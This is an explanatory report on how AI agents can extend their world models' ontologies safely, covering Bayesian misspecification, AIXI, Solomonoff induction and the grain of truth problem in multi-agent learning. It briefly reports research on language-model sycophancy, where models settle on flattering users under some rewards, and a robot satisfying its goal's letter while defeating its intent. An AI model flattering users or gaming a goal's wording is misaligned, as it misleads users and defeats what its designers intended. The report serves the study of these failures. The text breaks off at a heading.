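# Building AI World Models That Can Extend Their Own Ontology Safely

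## World models, ontologies and what it means to extend one

A world model is an agent's internal description of its environment, which the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. The model's ontology is the set of entities, variables and relations it uses to describe reality. Extending an ontology means changing the model so that it can express possibilities it could not express before. This matters for AI because every system starts with a limited ontology, reality may contain things outside it, and a system that acts on a faulty description can do harm before anyone notices the fault.

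The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea's history in AI. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a handmade model to answer questions about blocks on a table. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, since they did not scale to realistic settings and the world was "its own best model". Neural networks, which learn their internal approximations from data, revived the idea.

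The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve, given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. This definition suits this report because it does not specify a model's internal structure, and the problem of missing concepts arises in both hand-drawn maps and neural networks.

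### A robot meets a lift

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building and models it as rooms with doors between them. Corridors count as rooms. Every room has fixed neighbours, and every door is open or closed.

The robot never observes the whole state of the building. It gets camera pictures and wheel counts and infers the rest, for example whether a door two corridors away is open. The state of that door is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. The Shanghai team formalises the general case as a loop. The environment has a hidden state, the agent's action changes that state, and the agent receives a partial observation and then revises its belief, a probability distribution over the possible states.

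The robot is also unsure of the map. Its hypothesis space, the set of candidate descriptions among which it divides its belief, contains every arrangement of up to fifty fixed rooms. Its prior is the probability it gives each arrangement before seeing any data. Its utility function is a rule that gives each possible state or history a number for how much the agent wants it. Here the number is 1 when the day's parcels are in a room next to reception (one door away) and 0 otherwise.

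The robot leaves corridor A and enters a lift, which looks like a small room. The door shuts, and when it opens again, the robot is facing corridor B. No arrangement in the robot's hypothesis space contains a lift.

Some papers, such as *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), use "model" and "ontology" for the same thing. Keeping the two apart helps distinguish what a model happens to leave out from what its ontology cannot express. The robot's hypothesis space excludes a fifty-first room only because a programmer capped the count, since the vocabulary of rooms and doors could describe one. It excludes the lift because that vocabulary cannot describe a room whose neighbours change.

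### Bayes' rule and the zero that data cannot move

The robot revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and new evidence $e$,

$$P(h_i \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(e \mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}.$$

The numerator multiplies how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence by how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. The denominator rescales the results so that they sum to one. When the evidence rules some possibilities out, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a simpler two-step procedure, which sets the probabilities of the excluded possibilities to zero and then scales up the others by a common factor.

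Say the robot is weighing two maps. In one the small room opens on corridor A, and since the robot came in from there it gives this map 0.9. In the other the room opens on B, with probability 0.1. The robot allows that its camera mistakes one corridor for the other one time in a hundred. Now it sees corridor B. The second map rises to $0.99 \times 0.1 / (0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1) = 0.099/0.108$, or about 0.92. The hypothesis that the room travels, and stops at either corridor equally often, would have given this sight a probability of 0.5. But its prior was zero, so its new probability is

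$$\frac{0.5 \times 0}{0.108} = 0.$$

A thousand more rides would leave the probability at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that when a hypothesis predicts surprising evidence, observing that evidence raises the hypothesis's probability "unless it is zero to begin with".

A hypothesis that nobody listed is in the same position, since it has no term in the sum, but the problem is harder to fix. Statisticians commonly advise keeping a little probability on everything that is not logically impossible. That advice covers a hypothesis that someone has stated and dismissed, but not one that nobody has stated. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal study of agents who revise causal models, notes that an agent could shift some small probability onto the relevant models she was leaving out if she knew which ones they were, but she does not know.

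Most guarantees for Bayesian learning therefore assume realizability: the true description of the world is somewhere in the hypothesis space, with a prior above zero. When the assumption fails, the model suffers from misspecification, and one can still ask how far wrong each hypothesis is. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ gives the true frequencies of the outcomes $x$ and $Q$ gives the probabilities that a hypothesis predicts, then

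$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is the average extra surprise per observation from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is the truth, measured in bits (or in nats, with natural logarithms). Suppose the lift stops at A and B equally often. The map on which the small room opens on A gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, so its divergence from the truth is $0.5 \log_2(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 \log_2(0.5/0.01)$, about 2.3 bits per trip. The order matters, because exchanging $P$ and $Q$ would give about 0.9 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite when $Q$ rules out something that happens.

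### Four ways to change the space

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes searching within a space from changing the space, and notes that Bayesian inference usually takes its hypothesis space as already specified. A robot that expected eleven rooms and finds a twelfth is learning within the space. Its hypotheses already included a twelve-room map, even if it had given that map a low probability, and ordinary learning only shifts probability among existing hypotheses. Changes to the space itself come in at least four kinds, which differ in how much of the old description survives.

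The mildest kind of extension adds finer detail. For example, a robot that classed doors only as open or closed now recognises a door that stands ajar. Acquiring "ajar" differs from ordinary learning, such as finding out that a particular door is closed, because no earlier hypothesis made the distinction. Still, if the robot had counted ajar doors as closed, every new state falls under exactly one old state, and the old probabilities can still be used as totals. If "closed" had probability 0.3, then "shut" and "ajar" can share that 0.3, although the old model doesn't determine how to divide it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) calls this case refinement, a term it takes from the economists Karni and Vierø, and contrasts it with expansion, in which the set of possible states grows.

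Adding a new kind of entity to a world model expands its set of possible states. For example, none of the robot's old states cover a lift car hanging between two floors. The old probabilities already summed to one, so the robot can only give probability to the new states by taking it from the old ones.

Splitting or merging categories can change how a model groups things without changing which things it takes to exist. Suppose the robot classed the lift car as a room, and one of its general laws was that rooms have fixed neighbours. The lift car breaks that law, but the robot can split rooms into those that stay put and those that move, and apply the law only to the first kind. A merger happens when a robot that treated offices and corridors as different kinds of thing starts treating both as floor space between doors. Ordinary learning can move an object from one existing category to another,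 but it cannot change which categories the laws are about. The old word often stays in use with a new meaning, and Cao and Yang also count this as concept creation, since a new concept does not have to come with a new symbol.

The last kind of change replaces the whole scheme. The robot might give up rooms and doors and describe the building as a three-dimensional grid of solid and empty points, in which nothing corresponds exactly to "room". In De Blanc's example, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. Its new quantum ontology may contain no reference to atoms. Ordinary learning could have corrected the agent's estimate of how fast the atoms were moving, but it could not have revealed that atoms were the wrong thing to track.

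These kinds overlap. The lift car is a new entity if the robot had no concept like it, but half of a split category if the robot had been classing it as a room. In another of de Blanc's examples, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions and discovers that it has five. The change could be finer detail or one more place.

"Cannot express" is also a little imprecise. If the robot's hypotheses were programs in a general-purpose language, some long and ugly program about rooms and doors would reproduce a lift's behaviour. Cao and Yang address this by considering how much search a solution takes. One of their two conditions for a useful new concept is that it lets the system find solutions to some tasks that it could not previously solve within its search budget. This is often the relevant sense of "cannot express" for a system with finite computing power.

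### AIXI, an agent with nearly every hypothesis

One response to missing hypotheses is to start with so many that none are missing. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the extreme case. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing those inputs in response to its actions. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards each program whose output conflicts with the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs. It has no list of entities. Hutter remarks that any ontology is "implicit in these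 programs", and programs that include lifts are among AIXI's hypotheses from the start.

AIXI does not solve the problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that because AIXI is incomputable, it falls outside its own hypothesis space, so it cannot consider itself or another AIXI as part of the environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds that such Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. The weights on those hypotheses also matter, since *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI with a badly chosen prior may never come to act optimally.

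*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises the objection most relevant to real systems. AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. Any AI system running on hardware in the world, such as a robot, is part of its environment and smaller than it. Such a system cannot hold an exact model of the world, let alone one of every possible world, so its hypotheses normally have gaps.

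### What "safely" asks for

An agent extends its ontology safely if it meets three demands, and the lift tests each of them.

The robot's beliefs have to stay reliable, and good predictions alone do not guarantee this. Suppose the robot estimates, for each place, how often its camera mistakes one corridor for another. It may decide that the small room opens on A and that the camera is wrong half the time at that door. It then predicts A and B equally often, which matches how the lift behaves, so the KL divergence is zero. But its belief about the camera is false, and it may rely on that belief when the camera shows a person standing in the doorway.

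A robot's goals have to keep their intended meaning when it extends its ontology. Suppose its goal is to put parcels in a room next to reception. The lift car is next to reception when it is on the ground floor, so a robot that leaves the parcels there satisfies its utility function as written, but only until someone upstairs calls the lift. The programmers never intended this, but their definition assumed that a room's neighbours never change, so it does not settle whether the lift car counts. De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal loses its defined meaning in this way. AIXI avoids the problem because it receives its reward as an input whatever its ontology, but he considers this an unacceptable trade-off because builders care about what happens in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that.

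Finally, its behaviour has to be tolerable before the gap is closed. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* shows how this can go wrong. Even if surprises have made her abandon her beliefs several times, she always acts with certainty that the true model is among those she currently considers. A robot of that type would patch its map after the first ride and send the next load of parcels through the small room at full speed. Until the gap is closed, a robot need not perform well. It may be enough that it avoids steps it cannot undo and asks for help when the same door leads to two places.

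These demands can conflict. An agent that never changed its ontology could easily keep its goal fixed, but it would remain wrong about the lift.

Extending an ontology involves several problems, and a learner can fail at each one separately. When its hypothesis space doesn't contain the truth, its beliefs still change with the data, but they may settle on a bad answer or never settle. The problem is harder for agents that have to model other agents like themselves, because including the truth in their hypothesis space is difficult even in principle. The learner then has to notice the gap, invent a concept that fills it, and decide how much probability to give to hypotheses nobody had thought of. It also has to translate its goal into the new ontology, which would be easier if some concepts were guaranteed to translate, as the theory of natural latents proposes. Meanwhile, it has to keep choosing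 actions. Scientists faced most of these problems when one theory replaced another, and those episodes are now also used to test whether AI systems can make such a change.

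## What Bayesian learning does when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner still updates its beliefs when all its hypotheses are false. Each observation shifts probability from the hypotheses that predicted it badly to those that predicted it better, and in most cases the learner becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis. A short calculation shows which hypothesis that will be.

### Why belief gathers on the nearest hypothesis

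Suppose a learner has hypotheses $p_1, \dots, p_N$ with priors $w_1, \dots, w_N$, all above zero. The observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ come independently from a true distribution $P^*$, which is not among the hypotheses. The learner's belief after seeing data is its posterior. To compare two hypotheses, take the logarithm of their posterior odds. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, and each observation adds one term:

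$$\ln \frac{P(p_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(p_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \ln \frac{w_i}{w_j} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_i(x_t)}{p_j(x_t)}.$$

The prior's contribution stays fixed while the sum grows. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under the true distribution, which is a difference of two KL divergences:

$$\sum_x P^*(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, p_j) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, p_i).$$

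Of two hypotheses, the one with the smaller divergence from the truth gains a fixed amount of log-odds per observation on average, so its odds grow exponentially. With enough data, nearly all the probability goes to the hypothesis nearest to the truth. If the truth is on the list, it is the nearest hypothesis because its divergence is zero, which is why Bayesian learning works in that case.

A learner watching flips of a fair coin thinks that the probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, with equal priors. The divergence of the first hypothesis from the truth is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.7)$, about 0.087 nats, and that of the second is about 0.020. The difference is 0.067 nats per flip, so after 100 flips the expected log-odds are 6.7, or odds of roughly 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6. But if 44 or fewer of the 100 flips land heads, which happens about 14% of the time, the learner favours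 0.3 instead. By 1,000 flips, the chance that the learner favours 0.3 is below one in two thousand.

Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) restates it for a simple setting, with finitely many hypotheses and outcomes and independent observations from one fixed distribution. Every hypothesis must also give some probability to every outcome that can occur, since otherwise one such outcome would eliminate it. Belief settles on a single hypothesis only if there is a single nearest one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to infinite-dimensional hypothesis spaces, but requires further conditions on how large the space is and how much prior probability lies near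 its best points.

Some arguments for AI safety assume that the true theory is among the learner's hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that belief converges on the true theory if that theory has positive prior probability. Without that assumption, the calculation above shows that belief converges on the nearest false theory, and the learner's growing confidence does not reveal the error.

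### A learner that never settles

Now suppose the learner has two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.405, to the log-odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail subtracts the same amount. A fair coin is equally far from both hypotheses, so the expected change per flip is zero and the log-odds follow a random walk.

A random walk with steps of this size tends to move further from its starting point over time. Twelve more heads than tails gives odds of about 130 to 1. The learner has a 27% chance of being at least 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other after 100 flips, and about a 91% chance after 10,000. But the walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so the learner will forever switch between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other, passing through indifference each time. Berk's paper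 already contains an example in which the posterior has no limit of any kind.

The learner's predictions are much better than its beliefs. Its forecast for the next flip averages the two hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of flips is at least half of what either hypothesis assigns, because each started with a prior of one half. Its cumulative surprise therefore exceeds that of either hypothesis by at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however many times the coin is flipped. *Embedded Agency* describes the general form of this bound, which doesn't require realizability. The loss relative to a hypothesis with prior $w$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$. The paper also notes that the posterior may still oscillate, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, latent variables and causal structure may all be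 poor.

In both coin examples the truth lies between the hypotheses. An equal mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 is a fair coin, and so is a mixture with one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6. Bayes' rule cannot settle on a mixture, but Bervoets and colleagues study a rule that can. Their learner moves only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior, and $\gamma$ shrinks slowly as data accumulate, for example as $1/n$. They prove that its predictions converge to the nearest mixture of the hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the nearest single hypothesis. For both coins, their learner would end up giving heads a probability of one half.

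A learner can make better predictions and still favour the wrong state. In one of Bervoets and colleagues' examples, a learner takes a signal that is common in state A as strong evidence for state B. When A is true, a Bayesian learner becomes certain of B. The cautious learner stops at a probability of 7/24 for A, which is less wrong but still favours B. If the learner instead interprets the signal's direction correctly and misjudges only its strength, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious learner stops at a probability of 17/24 for it. Caution helps only when the nearest hypothesis is a bad one to believe, and the learner does not know in advance whether it is.

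### Wrong about the noise, then wrong about everything else

With a continuous parameter such as a coin's bias, the posterior also measures the learner's uncertainty. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews results showing that, under standard regularity conditions, the posterior still narrows to a bell curve around the nearest parameter, but the curve generally has the wrong width. For example, if a faulty sensor sends every reading twice and the learner treats the copies as independent, it counts twice as much data as it has, so its margin of error is too small by a factor of about 1.4. Collecting more data generally does not help, because every new reading also arrives twice.

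*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple case in which a small mistake in a model does a lot of damage. The learner predicts a number $Y$ from up to 50 input variables, using a linear formula plus random noise. It must infer how many of the inputs matter. Only the first four do, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The learner's one mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Each data point is, with equal probability, either an ordinary noisy one or an "easy" one, in which all the inputs and $Y$ are exactly zero.

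The hypothesis space contains the correct line, and the easy points lie exactly on it, so the best available hypothesis is a good one. But over 30 runs the learner concentrated its probability on formulas with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was around three times that of the best hypothesis, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It needed much more data to recover, and more still when 100 possible inputs were allowed. The same learner did very well when the data fitted its assumption about noise, and the extra inputs then made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from their simulations, without proving it, that the learner would probably never recover with infinitely many inputs.

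At many sample sizes, the posterior is spread over several bad formulas. Their blend, the average of their probability distributions, fits the data better than any single formula in the space, just as the average of 0.4 and 0.6 fits a fair coin better than either number. Bayes' rule favors this better fit, but the blend is unlike any linear formula, and its central prediction can be poor even when it assigns high probability to the data.

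Their remedy is to make the learner respond less to data. It raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\,P(\text{data} \mid h)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner ignores the data. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ by trying a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and measures how well a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the current posterior, would predict the next point. It then keeps the value with the lowest total loss. Measuring single hypotheses matters because an ordinary Bayesian choice of $\eta$ measures the blend of hypotheses instead and picks a value close to 1. In a version of the experiment with polynomial formulas, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 after 100 points and predicted well. In the main experiment it needed about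 twice as many points as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause similar trouble needs more study. A reduced learning rate also may only delay false certainty when the true hypothesis is missing. After 100 flips, a rate of 0.4 gives the learner with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6 odds of about 14 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, which is more sensible. But after 1,000 flips, the expected log-odds still correspond to more than $10^{11}$ to 1. Bervoets and colleagues prove that when there is a single nearest hypothesis, this kind of learner converges to the same false certainty as an ordinary Bayesian, so someone or something has to supply the missing hypothesis while the learner is still uncertain.

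### Nearest in prediction, bad for decisions

KL divergence measures surprise, which need not track what matters to the agent. Suppose the delivery robot records two things each time it passes a doorway: whether the light is on, which happens on half of trips, and whether a person is standing there, which happens on 1% of trips. Hypothesis A is exactly right about the light but puts the chance of a person at 0.1%. Hypothesis B is exactly right about people but puts the chance of the light being on at 60%. If the two events are independent, A's divergence from the truth is about 0.014 nats per trip and B's is about 0.020. After 1,000 trips, the expected log-odds correspond to odds of about 570 to 1 in favor of A.

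Now suppose that slowing down delays the robot by one second and that hitting someone is as bad as a 500-second delay. Slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a person being there is above 0.2%. The true chance and the chance under hypothesis B are both above that, but the robot is confident in A, so it drives through at full speed.

The measure can also give rare events too much weight. The penalty for an outcome grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero, so, as Jewson explains, removing an outlier or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values can move the nearest parameter a long way. Several of the methods he reviews therefore replace the logarithmic penalty with a different loss function, chosen for the task or for its resistance to outliers. This helps if the designers know which errors matter most, but it doesn't add anything to the ontology.

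An agent that acts faces a further problem, because its choices determine which data it sees. Suppose the robot can reach reception through the lobby or by a back corridor. The lobby takes 60 seconds when clear and 100 more when crowded; the corridor takes 80 seconds when clear and 40 more when crowded. The lobby is crowded on half of all trips and the corridor on a tenth, so the corridor is faster on average, at 84 seconds against 110. But the robot's ontology has only one variable for how often the building is crowded. Trips through the lobby move its estimate towards a half, which makes the corridor look faster, and trips through the corridor move it back towards a tenth, which makes the lobby look faster. The estimate therefore hovers around one third, where the two routes look equally fast, and the robot keeps taking the slower route on about 58% of its trips, however long it learns.

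*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory of such loops from economics to AI. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's action is optimal under the hypothesis that best fits the data the action produces. A bad action can persist because the agent never collects the data that would count against it. The paper's main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. It models sycophancy as the behaviour of an agent whose world model does not separate a user's approval from the correctness of an answer. Depending on the rewards, the agent either settles on flattery or cycles between flattery and honesty.

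Xu and colleagues also tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, under varying rewards. They report that, as their theory predicts, the models behaved safely only within limited ranges of the reward settings and abruptly stopped doing so outside them. These results are weaker evidence about what the models believe. The theory assumes a learner whose beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting hypotheses and who acts optimally given those beliefs, but a language model could behave as predicted without working that way. Even without the experiments, the theory implies that larger rewards for good behaviour may fail if the agent's ontology lacks the distinction that the rewards depend on.

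### Every computable hypothesis at once

All these failures start from a hypothesis space without the truth in it. Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964, on which AIXI's beliefs rest, is to include every hypothesis that a computer could evaluate. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes a hypothesis $\nu$. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) defines the mixture

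$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations and the sum runs over all computable probability distributions (strictly, over a slightly larger class). If the true distribution $\mu$ is computable, it is one of the terms, and dropping all the others leaves the dominance inequality:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(x_{1:n}).$$

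This is the same reasoning that limited the coin learner's loss to $\ln 2$. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total extra surprise is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ nats for any number of observations. It follows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t] \le K(\mu) \ln 2,$$

where $h_t$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the mixture's prediction at step $t$ is from the true probabilities. If the shortest description of the world has 1,000 bits, the errors over all time add up to no more than 693, so they must die away. They need not die away soon, since nothing in the bound prevents many of them from coming early. And even if the world is not computable, the mixture predicts nearly as well in the long run as any computable predictor.

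No computer can evaluate the mixture exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's prediction for each next bit of a binary sequence. Then a second program could run the first one at every step and output whichever bit it rated less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, so the error bound requires the mixture to learn it. But the mixture gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it never learns the sequence. A computer can produce estimates that converge on the right values, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows, but in general it cannot determine how close they are.

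The adversary also works against any predictor that a computer can run, so every such predictor has a computable pattern it will never learn. Approximating Solomonoff's mixture therefore moves the gaps in a real system's hypothesis space and may make them rarer, but cannot remove them.

The mixture also depends on the choice of universal computer, in effect a programming language. Changing the language changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, so the error bound also changes by a constant. This is harmless for prediction over a long enough time, but when the data are shorter than the translator, the predictions can be almost anything.

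The choice of language can permanently harm an agent that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct languages in which AIXI behaves absurdly. In one, made for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. When the agent averages over all the scramblings, its actions make no difference to what it expects, so every way of behaving counts as optimal.

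Their other construction starts from any computable policy, however foolish. It gives high prior weight to a "hell" hypothesis, under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates, and the remaining weight to the ordinary mixture. While the agent obeys, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the balance between them. Suppose the agent assigns 91% probability to the hell hypothesis and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating then has an expected value of at most 0.09, so an agent that expects more than 0.1 from obeying will obey. Every computable hypothesis, including the true one, still has positive prior probability. Including the truth is therefore enough for the agent to predict its observations well, but it does not ensure that the agent acts well, because the agent may never make the observation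 that would reveal the truth. Extra exploration can ease the problem, as Leike and Hutter note, but it is itself dangerous in a world with real hazards.

### Whether a universal language makes extension unnecessary

One can argue that a language able to express every computable theory never needs extending. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* takes this position. Its hypothesis class contains all such theories, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones", so in theory nobody needs to add to it. On this view, people find seemingly new concepts by searching a space that already contains them. When Einstein produced general relativity, which explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, he was locating a program that had always had a prior probability of $2^{-K}$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and argues that Solomonoff's method solves the problem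 of induction, despite being incomputable.

The argument is correct about expression. The disagreement is over how much "only search" leaves out.

Description length is one part of the problem. A theory that takes 100 bits more to state in a language without the right concept starts with a prior lower by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Evidence can make up the difference, but this would take about 1,000 flips of a fair coin if the two theories put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.6. Defenders of universality can fairly reply that a program may define the concept once and then reuse it, so the penalty applies only once. That reply works well for an agent with plenty of data and time to make mistakes, but much less well for one that has to act after three strange rides in a lift.

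Computing time is a more serious objection. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested $10^{18}$ of them per second would need around 40,000 years, and some of the programs would never finish running. A new concept that shortens the right theory from 100 bits to 60 makes the search a trillion times smaller. Cao and Yang's condition about the search budget depends on reductions of this kind. No machine that someone could build would be able to find most of what a universal language can express, and changing the language is one of the main ways to let a machine find a particular part of it.

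Unlimited computing power would answer both of those objections, but it would not help an agent find a concept inside a program that merely predicts well. Suppose the best program for predicting the robot's camera images is a long string of machine instructions. Something in its workings may correspond to a person in the doorway, but there is no general rule for finding it, and a different program with identical predictions may represent the person in another form or not at all. An agent told to make diamonds would have the same trouble finding diamonds in its program. Solomonoff's mixture uses only the program's output, which is enough for forecasting observations, but an agent whose goals or safety limits concern things in the world also needs to find those things inside the program.

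Designers could restrict the agent to a language in which every program has to name its objects, such as rooms and doors, so that the objects are easy to find. But even if such a language were universal, it might only be able to describe a world without those objects in a roundabout way. For example, the robot's best theory of the lift could be that the building contains an enormous computer, made of rooms and doors, which simulates a lift and sends the pictures to the robot's camera.

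## The grain of truth problem: agents that must model agents like themselves

An agent whose hypothesis space contains every computable world can still meet another agent like itself that falls outside that space, as AIXI would if it met a second AIXI. Adding a hypothesis for the second agent does not obviously help, because an agent that reasons over a larger space also behaves in new ways. Weaker systems have the same difficulty. An AI assistant working out what its user wants cannot simulate the user exactly, and the user cannot simulate the assistant exactly either.

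A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history (game theorists call it a strategy). An agent's best response is a policy that maximizes its expected reward, given its beliefs about the other agents' policies. Those beliefs contain a grain of truth if the agent's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses of agents whose priors give positive probability to every policy in the class. If such agents follow their best responses, they all have a grain of truth about each other.

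### Best responses that leave the class

The grain of truth problem can be solved for some very small classes of policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers a repeated version of the game and a class of policies that cooperate until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The class also includes a policy that never defects first. A player who expects an opponent from this class does best to cooperate until a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever, and that policy is also in the class.

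Adding one more policy can break this. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Suppose a player thinks its opponent probably always defects but may be playing tit-for-tat. If the player cares enough about later rounds, its best policy is to defect in the first round and then start cooperating if the opponent cooperated. No policy in the enlarged class does this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2016) gives a similar example and explains that adding the missing policy usually creates another best response outside the class.

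The class can fail even when it looks broad, as in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and A wins if the sides match while B wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and starts with a uniform prior over that probability. After seeing the other player show $h$ heads in $n$ rounds, each player gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ in the next round. If both care only about the current round and show heads when indifferent, A shows heads three times and then tails six times, while B shows heads once, tails five times and heads three times. In round ten, B is certain to show heads and A is certain to show tails, but A gives B's heads a probability of 5/11 and B gives A's tails a probability of 7/11.

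The prior covers every possible coin bias, but each opponent follows a rule that fixes every move, so neither is a biased coin. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use a version of this case to illustrate the economist John Nachbar's general point that it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that contains the players' own best responses. They also note that under a closely related learning rule each side comes up about half the time in the long run, so an observer who only counted heads might conclude that both players were randomising.

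When each player's prior covers every computable policy, no program can compute B's best response, which is to show whichever side B thinks A is less likely to show. The argument is the same one that showed Solomonoff's mixture to be incomputable. If a program could compute B's best response, A could run that program and show the same side. This copying policy would be computable, so B would have to learn to predict it, yet it would always show the side B thought less likely. If B's prior gives the copying policy a weight of one in a million, the contradiction appears by round 20. B's actual policy is therefore not computable, and an opponent whose prior covers only computable policies gives it a probability of zero.

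The problem also arises when computing time is limited. An agent that considers every policy needing up to one second per move will take more than a second to weigh them all, so an equal opponent will not consider that agent's policy. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

### What a grain of truth would achieve

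Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players learn to predict the game's future course accurately, and play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, values later rewards less than earlier ones and chooses a best response to its beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, or $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy.

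The dominance inequality that limits the errors of Solomonoff's mixture also limits those of a player with a grain of truth, so the player's forecasts must eventually become accurate. A best response to accurate forecasts is nearly a best response to the truth. The theorem's exact condition is a little weaker than a grain of truth. A player's beliefs must give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability, including events about the infinite future.

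The biased-coin players violate even this weaker condition. The theorem does not show that interesting beliefs can satisfy it in a game like matching pennies, and two later results suggested that they could not.

### Two impossibility results

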